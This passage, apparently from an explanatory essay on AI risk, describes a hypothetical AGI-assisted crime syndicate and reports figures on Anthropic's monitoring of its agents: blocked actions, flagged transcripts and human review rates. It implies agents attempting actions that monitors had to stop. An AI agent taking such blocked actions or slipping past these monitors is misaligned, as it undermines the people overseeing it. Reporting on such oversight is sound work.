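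*Keep the Future Human* imagines a crime syndicate that uses AGI to hack, impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once. People already know how to commit all of these crimes, so AI could help without being able to do research. With cheap assistants, the syndicate would not need a large and skilled staff.

Assistants could also do unintended harm because there would be so many of them. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026. Its monitoring system blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or more than 20,000 actions in a month. Another system checks the agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and people review about 50 of those.
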